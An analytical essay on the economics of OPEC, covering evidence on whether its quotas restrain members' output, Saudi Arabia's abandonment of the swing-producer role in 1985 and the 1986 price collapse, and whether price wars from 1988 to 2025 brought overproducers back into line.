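OPEC members could have exceeded their quotas often and still produced less oil than they would have without them. Nobody can observe how much they would have produced without quotas, so the effect can't be measured directly. Colgan tried four ways around this problem and concluded that OPEC rarely, if ever, constrains its members.

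He first compared each country's output in the five years before it joined OPEC with its output in the five years after. If OPEC restrained its members, growth in output should have slowed once they joined. On average, it continued at almost the same rate. Levi, in *Is OPEC a Paper Tiger?*, objects that countries may join because their oil industries are about to grow faster, in which case steady growth could be a sign of restraint. The comparison may also be some evidence about early membership, but it is very little evidence about quotas, because nearly all of the members joined before OPEC began to assign them in 1982.

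Colgan's count of months above quota is also weaker evidence than it appears. A group that wants to sell 20 million barrels a day, and expects every member to exceed its quota by 10 percent, can set quotas that add up to about 18.2 million. Every member will then cheat, and the group will still get the output it wanted. Colgan accepts this possibility, so he also looked for a relationship between quotas and output.

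If quotas matter, a member's output should rise and fall with its quota. Colgan compared the monthly change in each member's output with the change in its quota and found a statistically significant relationship only for Algeria and Libya. For the nine principal members together, changes in quotas accounted for at most 1.8 percent of the variation in monthly changes in output (R² = 0.018).

Levi considers this more persuasive than the count of violations, but a low R-squared doesn't mean that the members ignored their quotas. The relationship for the nine together was statistically significant. When their combined quota rose by 100,000 barrels a day, their output rose by about 15,000 in the same month, and they may have made the rest of the change earlier or later. In *Inscrutable OPEC?*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) working paper, Smith (2003) calculated that OPEC changed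 its quotas only once every 7.6 months on average, so in most months output varied while the quota stayed the same.

Suppose a group carries out every quota change in full but spreads it evenly over four months, and the quota changes once every eight months. In the month of a change, output moves by only a quarter of the required amount. If output also varies from month to month for other reasons, typically by about two-thirds of a quota change, quotas will explain less than 2 percent of the variation (an R-squared below 0.02), even though the members complied with every change. Colgan's result shows that quotas are a poor guide to next month's output, but it is less informative about whether they restrain output over a year.

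Colgan's remaining comparison is a better test of long-term restraint. A country's depletion rate is its annual production divided by its proven reserves, and members of an effective cartel should have lower depletion rates than similar countries outside it. Colgan compared 42 oil producers from 1980 onward. OPEC members depleted their reserves more slowly, but about four-fifths of the difference disappeared once he accounted for reserves per inhabitant, investment risk, type of government, wars, sanctions and world economic growth. The remaining difference was not statistically significant. The estimate for Saudi Arabia alone was larger and came close to significance, so Colgan thinks it plausible that Saudi Arabia restrains its output independently of OPEC.

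Colgan's method doesn't use quotas, so it avoids the problem of quotas that anticipate cheating. But Levi points out that accounting for investment risk could hide part of OPEC's effect. A government that has decided to hold back production has less need to attract foreign oil companies, and may let conditions for investors deteriorate. Colgan's method would then attribute the low output to those conditions rather than to the decision that led to them.

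Levi also disputes how much follows from a result that isn't statistically significant. Colgan estimated that OPEC members other than Saudi Arabia produced 6.6 percent less than his other factors predicted. In 2009, that came to 1.6 million barrels a day, or about 2 percent of world output. Colgan doubts that this amount could have a major effect on the price, even if OPEC were responsible for it. Levi thinks the amount is far from trivial. Smith cites an estimate that a 1 percent rise in price reduces world demand by only about 0.25 percent. At that rate, removing 2 percent of supply would raise the price by about 8 percent if no other producers made up the shortfall, an increase most oil exporters would welcome.

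### Evidence that members cooperate

Smith doubts that most earlier research could have detected a cartel if one existed. Suppose Saudi Arabia acted as a monopolist with 12 percent of the market. It would profit most by keeping the price only about a fifth above its marginal cost (the cost of producing one more barrel), because at higher prices buyers would use less oil and other producers would sell more. But estimates of marginal cost for OPEC members are uncertain by about half, so on Smith's assumptions, a test with a 5 percent chance of finding market power where none exists would have only about a 10 percent chance of detecting the monopoly.

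Smith therefore used a test that didn't depend on costs, counting how often one producer's output rose while the rest of its group's output fell, or the reverse. Among competing producers, such offsetting changes should happen about half the time, by chance. They should be more common in a cartel that could move production freely among its members, because members with lower costs would take over from those whose costs had risen. In what Smith calls a bureaucratic cartel, every change in shares requires a difficult negotiation, so members would mostly raise or lower their output together. This is the only arrangement he considers in which offsetting changes could happen much less than half the time.

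Using monthly data from 1973 to 2001, Smith found that OPEC members' output changes offset one another 33.0 percent of the time, compared with 45.8 percent for producers outside OPEC. He concluded that OPEC's members cooperate, but the difficulty of reaching agreement prevents them from cooperating fully.

The quota system may have made it harder for members to reach agreement. In the monthly data, members offset one another's output changes less often after 1982, perhaps because each country now had an explicit share to defend. The quarterly data showed no such change within OPEC, though members became less likely to offset output changes generally, including those of outsiders. Iraq's output offset the rest of OPEC's in 30.8 percent of quarters while it had a quota and in 50 percent after it became exempt in 1998. Smith would expect this increase if quotas hindered agreement, but the data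 cover only a few years of the exemption, during which Iraq was under international sanctions.

Smith criticizes researchers who treated parallel changes in output as a sign of collusion, since competing producers also respond alike when demand changes. His own method has the same weakness, because his conclusion depends on OPEC members moving in parallel unusually often. Comparing them with non-OPEC producers helps, because both groups face the same world demand. But many non-OPEC producers pump close to capacity, whereas some OPEC members have wells they can open or close quickly, so those members might move together more often even if they never cooperated.

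Smith found some signs that Saudi Arabia played a special role, but none were statistically reliable, and he says his results neither confirm nor rule out Saudi leadership. He also leaves open whether cooperation raised OPEC's prices or profits. Colgan and Smith therefore disagree less about OPEC's effects than it may seem, because Smith measured whether members coordinated, while Colgan looked for lower output.

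Galkin and colleagues tested the effect of quotas on output more directly, using quarterly data on eight members from 2000 to 2016. They took into account spare capacity, other members' compliance, and ratings of each country's economy, finances and politics. If a quota rose by 10 percent, output rose by about 8 percent in Kuwait, 7 percent in Qatar, 6 percent in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and 4 percent in Iran. In Venezuela, it rose by less than 1 percent. They found no significant response in Algeria or Nigeria.

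This is much stronger evidence of an effect than Colgan found, and it partly reverses his ranking, since Algeria was one of the two countries whose monthly output he found followed its quota. Quarterly figures give members more time to adjust, which probably explains some of the difference. But the direction of cause is uncertain. Galkin and colleagues also found that OPEC raises its total quota when prices and demand are high. A producer would probably want to sell more at such times even without a quota, and the study's estimates for individual countries don't directly account for world demand or the oil price. Some of the apparent compliance may therefore be a response to the market.

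Their results show that a member can exceed its quota and still be restrained by it. Kuwait and Qatar responded most strongly to their quotas, yet exceeded them by an average of 4 to 5 percent. Both may have treated the quota as a reference point, producing a little more than it allowed whether it was high or low. Algeria averaged 13 percent over its quota and didn't seem to respond to it at all.

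In a competitive market, the oil that is cheapest to produce should generally be extracted first. In *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC*, Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2017) used detailed data from 1970 to 2014 to calculate how much extra the world had spent producing the same amount of oil because expensive sources had displaced cheap ones. They attributed $105 billion to $163 billion of this extra cost, or 14 to 22 percent, to OPEC's market power.

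That is hard to reconcile with the view that OPEC members produce what they would have produced anyway, but it doesn't show that the quotas were responsible. The data begin 12 years before OPEC adopted quotas, and Saudi Arabia could have caused much of the waste by restricting its own output. Overall, the evidence suggests some restraint, at least among the Gulf producers, but nobody has convincingly separated the effect of the quotas from what those countries would have chosen on their own.

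### Broken agreements and undemanding ones

An agreement to limit output can fail because its members break it, or because it only required what they would have done anyway. Compliance depends on how a country's output compares with its quota, and restraint on how that output compares with what the country would have produced without an agreement. The table shows how the two can differ for a single country, in barrels a day.

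| Output with no agreement | Quota | Actual output | Excess over quota | Oil held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | 16 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 16 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| 15 | 16 | 15 | none | 0 |

Comparing a country's output with its quota shows whether it cheated, but not whether the quota reduced its output. Suppose a country would produce 20 barrels without an agreement. If it produces 18 against a quota of 16, it has cheated, but the agreement has still kept two barrels off the market. A country with the same quota that would have produced only 15 anyway has a better compliance record, even though the agreement has not reduced its output.

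Colgan draws on an argument by George Downs and colleagues that governments tend to write agreements that don't require them to change much, so high compliance may only mean that the terms were easy. OPEC's persistent overproduction suggests that easy terms weren't its main problem, because members wouldn't choose to exceed a limit higher than what they wanted to produce. The quotas usually required some restraint, but it is uncertain how much they required and how much of it members delivered.

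Governments can also have reasons to keep an agreement that doesn't restrain them. Colgan found that OPEC members host diplomats from about nine more countries than comparable oil producers do. He thinks OPEC's reputation as a powerful cartel brings its members prestige abroad and political credit at home, whether or not it is accurate. The Cato Institute (2023), an American think tank that favors free markets, similarly describes OPEC as "more a political club than an effective oil cartel". On this view, members have good reason to keep announcing quotas but little reason to make them strict.

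The two failures need different remedies. Better monitoring and a credible threat of punishment can help when members break an agreement that requires them to produce less than they otherwise would. They achieve nothing when the limit is above what everyone intended to produce, and lowering the limit will probably lead to more cheating. A floor on AI safety research would have the same problem. A developer that already devoted 15 percent of its research labor to safety could meet a 10 percent floor without changing anything. Its compliance report might look better than that of a developer that had raised its share from 3 percent to 9.

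## What does a swing producer do, and why did Saudi Arabia give up the role in 1985?

In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia was OPEC's swing producer, changing its own output to hold the group's price steady. It gave up the role in 1985, when it was selling less oil than at any time since the 1960s.

Suppose buyers want 18 barrels a day from a group of exporters at the group's target price of $28 a barrel. The other members have agreed to produce 12, which leaves 6 for the swing producer. If they produce 14 instead, the swing producer can sell only 4 without pushing the price down. Its revenue falls by $56 a day, from $168 to $112, and theirs rises by the same amount, from $336 to $392.

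The swing producer also has to absorb changes that nobody in the group caused. If buyers want 16 barrels instead of 18, perhaps because an outsider has opened a new field, the group's sales fall by 11 percent but the swing producer's fall by a third.

This arrangement makes cheating more profitable. In the earlier example of five equal producers, a cheater gained 35 by producing one extra unit. If another producer had cut output by one unit to hold the price, the cheater would have gained 45 instead. Griffin (1992), in *OPEC and World Oil Prices*, calls this a serious defect of the strategy. In principle, Saudi Arabia matched each barrel of overproduction with an equal cut, so cheating carried no penalty.

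### What the role requires

A swing producer needs spare capacity because it has to raise output when other producers lose theirs. Between 1978 and 1980, as Iran went through a revolution and then a war, its output fell by 3.6 million barrels a day and Saudi output rose by 1.6 million, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2004). A weak market leaves producers with spare capacity, and Saudi Arabia had plenty by 1985.

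Low costs also help a swing producer. *Saudis Losing Grip on Oil Prices* (Los Angeles Times, March 1987) put the cost of pumping oil in the Middle East at between 50 cents and $3 a barrel. A producer with such low costs still earns a large profit on the few barrels it sells. It can also threaten to open all its wells, since it would make money at prices that ruin its rivals.

A swing producer also needs savings to pay its bills while sales are low. The CIA's *OPEC* (1985), an intelligence assessment written that June, estimated Saudi Arabia's fairly liquid foreign assets at $95 billion, about a third below their peak three years earlier.

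Finally, the producer has to be willing to lose market share, and influence along with it. The CIA doubted that the Saudis would put up with this for much longer, particularly if Iran overtook them as OPEC's largest producer.

Even a willing swing producer can cut only as much as it produces. The one in the example can absorb a loss of at most 6 barrels. Saudi Arabia had to keep its output well above zero, because it needed oil for its own use and the natural gas that comes up with the oil. The CIA estimated that the country would have nothing left to export if output fell to about 1.5 million barrels a day.

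### From 10 million barrels a day to 2.3 million

Accounts of the decline in Saudi oil output often compare a monthly figure with a yearly one. Output was above 10 million barrels a day from October 1980 to August 1981, according to Oil & Gas 360's *The 1980s*, which uses data from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), but the yearly average never reached 10 million. The lowest month was August 1985, at 2.34 million in the EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (1986), while the average for that year was 3.39 million. Output fell at least 77 percent between the 1980–81 peak and August 1985, and 66 percent between the yearly averages for 1980 and 1985.

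The sources' figures also cover different output. The state-owned company Aramco reported producing 3.04 million barrels a day in 1985, according to MEES's *Highlights from Aramco's 1985 Annual Report* (1986). Part of the gap between this and the EIA's figure probably exists because the EIA includes half the output of a zone that Saudi Arabia shared with Kuwait.

The table gives the Energy Information Administration's yearly averages in millions of barrels a day. It counts Ecuador and Gabon, two small members that left OPEC in the 1990s, as non-OPEC producers.

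| Year | Saudi Arabia | Rest of OPEC | Non-OPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 9.9 | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| 1981 | 9.8 | 12.7 | 33.6 |
| 1982 | 6.5 | 12.3 | 34.7 |
| 1983 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 35.8 |
| 1984 | 4.7 | 12.8 | 37.0 |
| 1985 | 3.4 | 12.8 | 37.8 |
| 1986 | 4.9 | 13.4 | 38.0 |

In 1981, output fell by 4 million barrels a day in the rest of OPEC but barely changed in Saudi Arabia. Then, between 1981 and 1985, Saudi output fell by 6.4 million barrels a day while the other members' combined output hardly changed, so Saudi Arabia in effect took the whole of OPEC's decline.

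Other members made cuts too. Gately (1986), in *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse*, calculated that Kuwait cut its output by almost 60 percent between 1979 and 1985 and Libya by almost 50 percent. But Iran and Iraq, which were at war with each other, were recovering from very low output and together added 1.3 million barrels a day between 1981 and 1985. This roughly cancelled the cuts made by the remaining members.

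Most of the decline had causes outside OPEC. World output fell by 2.1 million barrels a day between 1981 and 1985, and non-OPEC output rose by 4.2 million. Britain, Mexico and Norway accounted for about a third of that rise. None of them had promised OPEC anything, so they weren't cheating. The high price that Saudi Arabia was defending had encouraged companies to drill in places like these and customers to use less oil, so the longer Saudi Arabia defended the price, the harder it became to do so.

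### The last months of the role

In October 1984 OPEC lowered its ceiling to 16 million barrels a day, including a Saudi quota of 4.35 million. By the following spring, 12 of the 13 members were producing at or above their quotas, according to the CIA, and Nigeria at times exceeded its quota by more than 300,000 barrels a day.

Iran had until then held back some output to support the price. But its revenue had fallen, partly because Iraq was attacking tankers carrying its oil, and in April 1985 its parliament reportedly ordered the national oil company to sell much more. Iran authorized discounts and shuttled crude to safer anchorages in the southern Gulf. Its output rose from 1.8 million barrels a day in January to about 2.7 million in April, which quickly offset a Saudi cut. Saudi Arabia was subsidizing Iraq in its war with Iran, so it was especially awkward that Saudi restraint was now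 leaving Iran more customers.

Monthly output data from the Energy Information Administration allow a rough estimate of how much of the Saudi shortfall was due to cheating. The other members' quotas added up to 11.65 million barrels a day. Whatever they produced above that came out of Saudi sales, and so did any amount by which OPEC's total sales fell short of the ceiling. The table splits the shortfall between these two causes, in millions of barrels a day.

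| 1985 | Saudi output | Shortfall from Saudi quota | Others' overproduction | OPEC sales below ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 3.47 | 0.88 | 1.12 | −0.24 |
| June | 2.42 | 1.93 | 0.04 | 1.89 |
| August | 2.34 | 2.01 | 0.72 | 1.29 |

In April, cheating accounted for the entire shortfall, and OPEC as a whole was still selling slightly more than its ceiling. By June, the other members' combined output almost exactly matched their quotas, and nearly all of the shortfall came from weak sales. In August, cheating accounted for a little over a third of the shortfall.

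These numbers are approximate. For May, the CIA put the other members' overproduction at about 950,000 barrels a day, while the EIA's later figures imply about 560,000. The two causes also overlap. The CIA attributed that month's drop in sales mainly to buyers delaying purchases because they expected OPEC's price to fall, and overproduction was one reason to expect that.

Still, if every other member had kept to its quota in August and total sales had been the same, Saudi Arabia would have sold only about 3.1 million barrels a day. The CIA thought the Saudis were unwilling to stay much below 3.5 million for more than a few months. Perfect compliance would have eased the burden on Saudi Arabia that summer, but probably not enough to make the role acceptable to the Saudis.

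### Netback pricing

Saudi Arabia had been losing customers partly because it charged OPEC's official price while other members offered discounts. In the late summer and autumn of 1985, it began selling crude under netback contracts, which based the crude price on what the refined products eventually sold for.

Suppose the gasoline, heating oil and other products from a barrel sell for $30, and the contract guarantees the refiner $3 for costs and profit. The refiner then pays the exporter $27 for the crude. If the products sell for only $18, it pays $15. The refiner keeps its $3 either way, so the exporter bears the whole drop in price.

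Under an ordinary contract, a refiner that buys crude for $27 a barrel and then sells the products for $18 loses $9 a barrel before counting its own costs. Crude from the Gulf spends weeks at sea, so this risk is serious in a falling market and gives refiners a good reason to buy less. A netback contract removes the risk, so the refiner can buy as much as it can process.

Netback pricing also removes a brake on falling prices. Refiners who pay a fixed price for crude cut output when product prices fall, which limits the supply of products. Under netbacks they keep refining, the extra products push prices down further, and the price of crude automatically follows.

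American importers paid an average of $18.48 a barrel for Saudi crude loaded in December 1985 and $28.08 for British crude loaded that month, according to the Energy Information Administration. The difference in quality can't explain a gap that large. The Saudi oil would have reached American refineries in the new year, when refined products were already getting cheaper, and netback contracts would have reduced the price paid to the exporter accordingly.

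Whether netbacks caused the price collapse is less clear. An article in the newsletter Energy Detente, *What else did the price crash do*, argued that they were probably a result of it. OPEC's output rose by 3.6 million barrels a day between August and December 1985, and the extra oil would have been hard to sell at the old price under any contract. Netbacks probably sped up the fall by persuading refiners to take the oil at once. They lasted only from late 1985 through most of 1986, according to Mabro (2001) in *Oil Pricing Regimes*.

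### The collapse of 1986

Saudi Arabia said it wanted to get its output back to its quota quickly, according to Hartshorn's *Netbacks and the Price Collapse*. This meant roughly tripling its exports, by adding about 2 million barrels a day. Output reached 3.9 million barrels a day in October, 4.2 million in November and 4.7 million in December, when it passed the quota.

That month OPEC as a whole agreed to seek a larger share of the market, its former deputy secretary general Fadhil Chalabi recalled in *Saudi Arabia again key to global crude oil market outlook* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1998). The Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, said the aim was a "fair share" of world sales, according to Jordan's *Boom to bust* (2016).

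Prices held up at first. Crude imported into the United States averaged $25.81 a barrel in November 1985, excluding shipping costs, and still averaged $21.45 in January. The price fell to $12.56 by March and $9.72 in July, 62 percent below its November level. The average for the first ten months of 1986 was about half the average for 1985. Meanwhile, Saudi output rose to 6.43 million barrels a day in August 1986, and OPEC's rose to 21 million.

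Saudi Arabia fared far better than most exporters. Gately found that its extra sales almost made up for the lower price, while OPEC's total revenue fell sharply. Saudi Arabia was probably better off than at its low point the previous summer. Hartshorn's figures imply that it exported about 1 million barrels a day in August 1985, worth around $26 million a day at the average price of American imports. If home use stayed the same, it exported about 4.5 million barrels a day in July 1986, worth around $44 million a day even at that month's very low price.

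In August 1986 OPEC's members agreed in Geneva to restrict output again, and Saudi Arabia cut its production by a quarter the next month. King Fahd dismissed Yamani in October. In December the members adopted a ceiling of 15.8 million barrels a day and a target price of $18. In return for accepting that price, Saudi Arabia insisted on a guaranteed quota of about 25 percent of OPEC's output, according to MERIP.

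The four American companies that were Aramco's partners then agreed to buy Saudi crude at $18, which ended the netback contracts. By March 1987 Saudi Arabia had cut its output to about 2.5 million barrels a day, well below its new quota of 4.1 million. The Los Angeles Times described it as the swing producer again. This was another brief low, since output averaged 4.3 million for all of 1987.

### Punishment or retreat?

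Many accounts say Saudi Arabia caused the collapse to punish members who cheated, and some evidence from 1985 supports them. At a meeting in Taif, shortly before the CIA finished its assessment, Yamani delivered a statement from King Fahd warning that Saudi Arabia would stop supporting the price if other members kept breaking the rules. Yamani threatened to retaliate by cutting prices and raising exports, and the CIA noted that this threat had made members comply before. Griffin found that after August 1985 Saudi Arabia matched other members' overproduction with its own, although in later statistical work such retaliation appeared only in simulations of unusually heavy cheating.

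The other explanation is that Saudi Arabia could no longer afford the role. The CIA calculated that if output averaged 2 million barrels a day at existing prices, the government would collect about $30 billion that year and run a deficit of about $20 billion. It believed the Saudis wanted a deficit of no more than about $10 billion. They had already made the first spending cuts aimed at Saudi citizens. By February 1986 the country's reserves were down to an estimated $60 billion, enough to last four years at the previous rate of spending, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Saudis, tired of being fall guys, get serious about oil price war*.

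Griffin and Neilson (1994), in *The 1985-86 Oil Price Collapse and Afterwards*, give this explanation a more exact form. They found that in the summer of 1985, Saudi profits fell below the Cournot level, which is 225 in the five-producer example. A swing producer that holds the price at 55 earns 45 on each unit it sells, so once it is selling fewer than 5 units of its quota of 9, it would be better off if the agreement collapsed. It doesn't need to want to punish anyone. (Five-ninths is 56 percent, and Saudi Arabia was at 54 percent of its quota in August 1985, but the numbers in the example are invented and the match is a coincidence.)

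The CIA assessment predates the decision and contains important errors. According to the assessment, a unilateral price cut was unlikely to win Saudi Arabia much market share and might destroy OPEC. Yet the Saudi share of OPEC's output nearly doubled in a year, from 16 percent to 31 percent. The assessment is better evidence of the pressures on the Saudi government than of its intentions, but it raises the possibility that Saudi Arabia complained publicly about cheating so that it could lower its price and have other members take the blame.

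Saudi Arabia could have given up the swing role either to punish quota cheats or to recover lost income, and the best clue to its motive may be how much it raised output. In the autumn of 1985, it raised output only to about its quota, as a country that mainly wanted its income back would do. To punish cheats, it would probably have gone further, and it had enough idle wells to do so easily. By August 1986, however, it was producing almost 50 percent more than its old quota, and it cut back as soon as the others agreed to cut too. It probably gave up the role in 1985 because restraint had become too expensive, and then used the low price to press others for a better agreement.

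Those others included producers outside OPEC. Yamani saw Britain as the key to an agreement between members and outsiders, according to The Christian Science Monitor, but the British government agreed to nothing. It left output to the oil companies, and its Treasury argued that cheaper oil would if anything help the economy. British output in 1986 was almost the same as in 1985, while Mexico's fell by 11 percent and US output fell by 3 percent. The low price did slow the growth of non-OPEC output as a whole. That output grew by almost a million barrels a day each year from 1980 to 1985, but by only about 200,000 a year over the next three, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2004).

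## Do price wars bring cheating producers back into line?

Price wars among oil exporters have usually ended with a new agreement to cut output. This is weaker evidence that punishment works than it seems, because a low price gives every exporter a reason to cut, whether or not it had cheated. Saudi Arabia let the price fall again in 1988, 1997, 2014 and 2020, and these episodes give some evidence of why the other exporters went back to limiting output.

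### How extra oil can punish anyone

Flooding the market lowers the price for every exporter, including the one that does it. It can still work as a punishment because exporters differ in how much revenue they lose and how long they can bear the losses.

Suppose a large exporter sells 9 million barrels of oil a day at $70 each and could quickly increase its output to 11 million. Each barrel costs it $5 to produce. A small exporter that has exceeded its quota sells 1.8 million barrels a day, which cost it $25 each to produce, and it has no spare capacity. The large exporter then raises its output to 11 million barrels a day. The table shows both producers' daily profits at various prices.

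| Price | Large exporter | Small exporter |
|---|---|---|
| $70 (before the flood) | $585 million | $81 million |
| $50 | $495 million | $45 million |
| $40 | $385 million | $27 million |
| $25 | $220 million | nothing |

At $50, the large exporter has lost 15 percent of its profit and the small one 44 percent. The large one loses a smaller share because it sells more barrels and earns more on each.

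Savings then determine which producers can withstand low prices. Takin and Takin (2015) note in *The price of oil and OPEC* that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the UAE and Qatar could draw on reserve funds or borrow easily. Other members had larger populations and budget deficits, and most were already producing near capacity, so they couldn't make up for a lower price by selling more. Arab Center Washington DC's *OPEC Is Pushing Down Oil Prices Despite a Cash Crunch* compares the method to what John D. Rockefeller called giving competitors "a good sweating".

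Some cheaters are harder to punish with a price war. A government with idle wells may respond to a low price by pumping more to protect its budget. Companies also tend to keep a field running once they have paid for it, as long as the price covers their daily costs. A price war is therefore better at discouraging new fields than at closing the one that caused the dispute.

### Four price wars compared

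The table relies mainly on two histories written during the 2020 price war, Blair's *OPEC and How it Has Dealt with Oil Price Crashes* (2020) and Blas's *History shows the 2020 oil-price war won't end soon* (2020). Blas doesn't count 1988 as a price war. The figures for that year come from the Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Step Up Oil Output, Spark Market Free-for-All*. Output is in millions of barrels a day.

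| | 1988 | 1997–99 | 2014–16 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Overproduction by the UAE, Kuwait and others | Venezuelan overproduction | Growth of US shale oil | Russia's refusal to cut further |
| Output | Saudi output rose from 4.3 to over 5 | OPEC quotas rose by 2 | Saudi Arabia declined to cut | OPEC dropped all limits |
| Price | $18.39 to $12.60 | About $20 to under $10 | Above $115 to about $27 | $66 to $31 by March 9, then lower |
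| Length | A few months | 17 months | 22 months | About five weeks |
| Agreement | New quotas in November | Cuts of 4.3 in three steps | OPEC+ and its first joint cuts | Joint cut of 9.7 |
| Later compliance | Kuwait and the UAE soon overproduced again | Heavy overproduction by 2004 | US producers never joined | Overproduction a problem again by 2024 |

The 1988 episode looks most like a punishment for cheating. Saudi Arabia had generally kept to its quota for almost two years while others exceeded theirs, and OPEC was producing about 2 million barrels a day more than the market needed. The Saudi Council of Ministers then declared that it would not let other members expand at the kingdom's expense. But OPEC Listener, an information service, thought Saudi budget problems mattered at least as much. Flooding the market might reduce Saudi revenue, but holding back while others sold more could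 reduce it further.

Whatever its purpose, the price war didn't stop cheating for long. Overproduction by Kuwait and the UAE was among the grievances Iraq cited before it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. King Fahd may have weakened the threat of another price war. According to MERIP, he publicly promised in 1988 and 1989 to try to keep the price at $18 a barrel, so a member that believed him could expect any future price war to be short.

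Venezuela was the main offender in the mid-1990s and had exceeded its quota for about four years. Fadhil Chalabi, a former OPEC official, told the Oil & Gas Journal that Saudi Arabia held its output at 8 million barrels a day from 1993 to 1997 while OPEC's total rose by 4 million. OPEC raised its quotas by 2 million barrels a day at a meeting in Jakarta in November 1997. According to Fortune (2015), many members were already producing at full capacity, so the decision partly legalized existing cheating.

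Blas describes this as a Saudi attack on Venezuela's growing share of the American market. Saudi oil minister Ali Naimi said the increase was needed to meet Chinese demand. Either way, the Saudis did not foresee the Asian financial crisis, which made the price fall much further than the extra oil alone would have.

Saudi Arabia then demanded that Venezuela and the other overproducers keep to their quotas, and OPEC made three cuts between April 1998 and April 1999. But Venezuela may have complied because Hugo Chávez, who became president in February 1999, wanted higher prices rather than higher output. The price war may have helped discredit the earlier policy, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the change in government.

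In the 2014 price war, OPEC mainly targeted producers outside the cartel. Saudi Arabia, Venezuela, Mexico and Russia discussed a joint cut that November, but Mexico and Russia refused, and days later OPEC left its quotas unchanged. Behar and Ritz (2017) built a model in which OPEC can either accommodate its rivals at a high price or try to squeeze them out at a low one. In the model, squeezing rivals out becomes more attractive when shale grows, demand grows more slowly, output rises elsewhere or OPEC becomes less cohesive. It becomes less attractive when shale is cheaper to produce, because the price has to fall further to drive companies out.

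Some American companies went bankrupt, but US output was growing again within a few years and later set new records. Russia joined the cuts in 2016, after about two years of low prices. It had never been bound by OPEC's quotas, so this was a new agreement rather than a return to compliance. Behar and Ritz also suggest that the squeeze may have damaged cohesion within OPEC.

In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, OPEC proposed increasing the joint cuts from 2.1 million to 3.6 million barrels a day if Russia and the other partners took part. Russia refused. According to AGSIW, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, OPEC couldn't keep cutting without Russia, because that would have made any threat to retaliate against Russian overproduction meaningless. OPEC abandoned all limits, and Saudi Arabia announced that it would raise output to record levels.

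Five weeks later, Russia agreed to a joint cut well over twice the size of the one it had refused. The oil market had changed drastically by then, so the agreement was not necessarily a victory for Saudi Arabia. *A class of short-term models for the oil industry addressing speculative storage* (2020) puts that year's fall in demand at seven to ten times the standard deviation of earlier shocks. US crude briefly sold for below zero on April 20, eight days after the agreement, so the price collapse had causes other than the price war.

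### The disputed increases of 2025

By early 2025, eight OPEC+ members were voluntarily holding back 2.2 million barrels a day beyond the group's other cuts. They planned to restore this output gradually by September 2026, starting with about 130,000 barrels a day in April 2025. On April 3 they unexpectedly announced an increase of 411,000 for May, three times the planned step. Similar increases followed, and by September 2025 they had restored all of it, a year early (Fakti.bg, 2026).

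People involved in the decision said at the time that it was meant to punish cheating. Reuters' *Seeking to punish cheaters, Saudi Arabia pushes OPEC+ to open oil taps* (2025) quotes three anonymous OPEC+ sources who said the main reason was Saudi anger at Kazakhstan and other overproducers. *OPEC+ To Further Speed Up Oil Output Hikes* (Astakhova and Ghaddar, May 2025) reported an explicit threat to continue the large increases unless Iraq, Kazakhstan and other laggards complied.

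Compliance did improve, but mostly because quotas increased. S&P Global (2025) estimated that members with quotas exceeded their combined limit by 319,000 barrels a day in March but were 28,000 below it in May, an improvement of 347,000. The limit rose by roughly 540,000 barrels a day over those two months, so the group's output must have risen by about 190,000.

Some producers within that total showed restraint. Iraq cut its output by 50,000 barrels a day in May and fell below its quota, while Russia, Kuwait and Oman held theirs flat even though they were allowed to produce more. But members had also promised to cut a further 378,000 barrels a day that month to compensate for earlier overproduction. The group still produced about 350,000 barrels a day more than that promise allowed.

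Kazakhstan, the worst offender, barely responded. It produced 1.76 million barrels a day in May, 18 percent above its quota. American companies had just expanded its largest oilfield, Tengiz, and the government argued it had little control over fields run by foreign firms. Chevron's chief executive told analysts that the company had not been told to cut output there, according to Gulf News' *Saudis double down on seismic OPEC+ shift to sink oil prices*. Kazakh output averaged 1.78 million barrels a day in 2025, 239,000 more than in 2024, according to The Astana Times' *UAE Exit Puts OPEC+ and Kazakhstan's Oil Strategy to Test* (2026).

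Kazakhstan's output did fall in early 2026, but the drop and recovery were so sudden that they look more like a disruption than a decision to comply. The figures in Trend's *Kazakhstan to increase oil output under new OPEC+ production plan* (2026) imply about 1.2 million barrels a day in January and give 1.73 million in March.

Many analysts thought Saudi Arabia mainly wanted a larger share of the market. Bousso (2025) notes in *Saudi plays short and long game with OPEC+ production gamble* that its share of world output had fallen to 11 percent in 2024, from an average of 13 percent over three decades. Apart from the UAE, it was the only OPEC+ producer with room to raise output substantially, so it stood to gain most when everyone's quota rose. The increases continued after measured compliance had improved, which fits this explanation well. But according to The National (2025), officials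 rejected it, and the main aim was to keep the group together.

OPEC+ attributed the increases to "healthy market fundamentals" (quoted in Argus Media, 2025). Oil demand usually rises in the northern summer, and Saudi Arabia used its extra May output at home, where hot weather and preparations for the Hajj had raised consumption. Prices also recovered somewhat between late May and early June. But the April decision came within hours of sweeping new American tariffs, which made a fall in demand more likely. Strong demand helps explain why the market could absorb the oil, but it is a weaker explanation for why the eight accelerated the increases when they did. Some sources suggested that they also wanted to please President Trump, who had been calling for cheaper oil.

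The explanations are compatible. Anger at overproducers probably explains when the first large increase came, and market share probably explains why the increases continued. Ul-Haq and Hickin (2025) estimate in *OPEC+'s extra barrels mostly made of paper* that by July the members had added only 160,000 of the nearly 960,000 barrels a day they had pledged. An increase that small is a very mild punishment, so Kazakhstan's failure to respond doesn't tell us much about what a full price war would have achieved.

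### What it costs the punisher

Low production costs protect a country's profit on each barrel but not its budget. According to Arab Center Washington DC, by 2025 Saudi Arabia needed an oil price of about $96 a barrel to cover government spending, because it was paying for very large construction projects. Prices had fallen about 15 percent that year by early July. An exporter would have to sell almost 18 percent more oil to earn the same revenue, but Saudi output rose by only 2 percent in May.

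A producer that starts a price war can run out of money before the others give in. In 1998 the Saudi budget was already in deficit, which Chalabi considered an important difference from 1986. Price wars have also hurt the careers of the Saudi oil ministers who led them. Yamani lost his post in 1986, and Naimi was replaced in May 2016, a few months before Saudi Arabia agreed to cut production.

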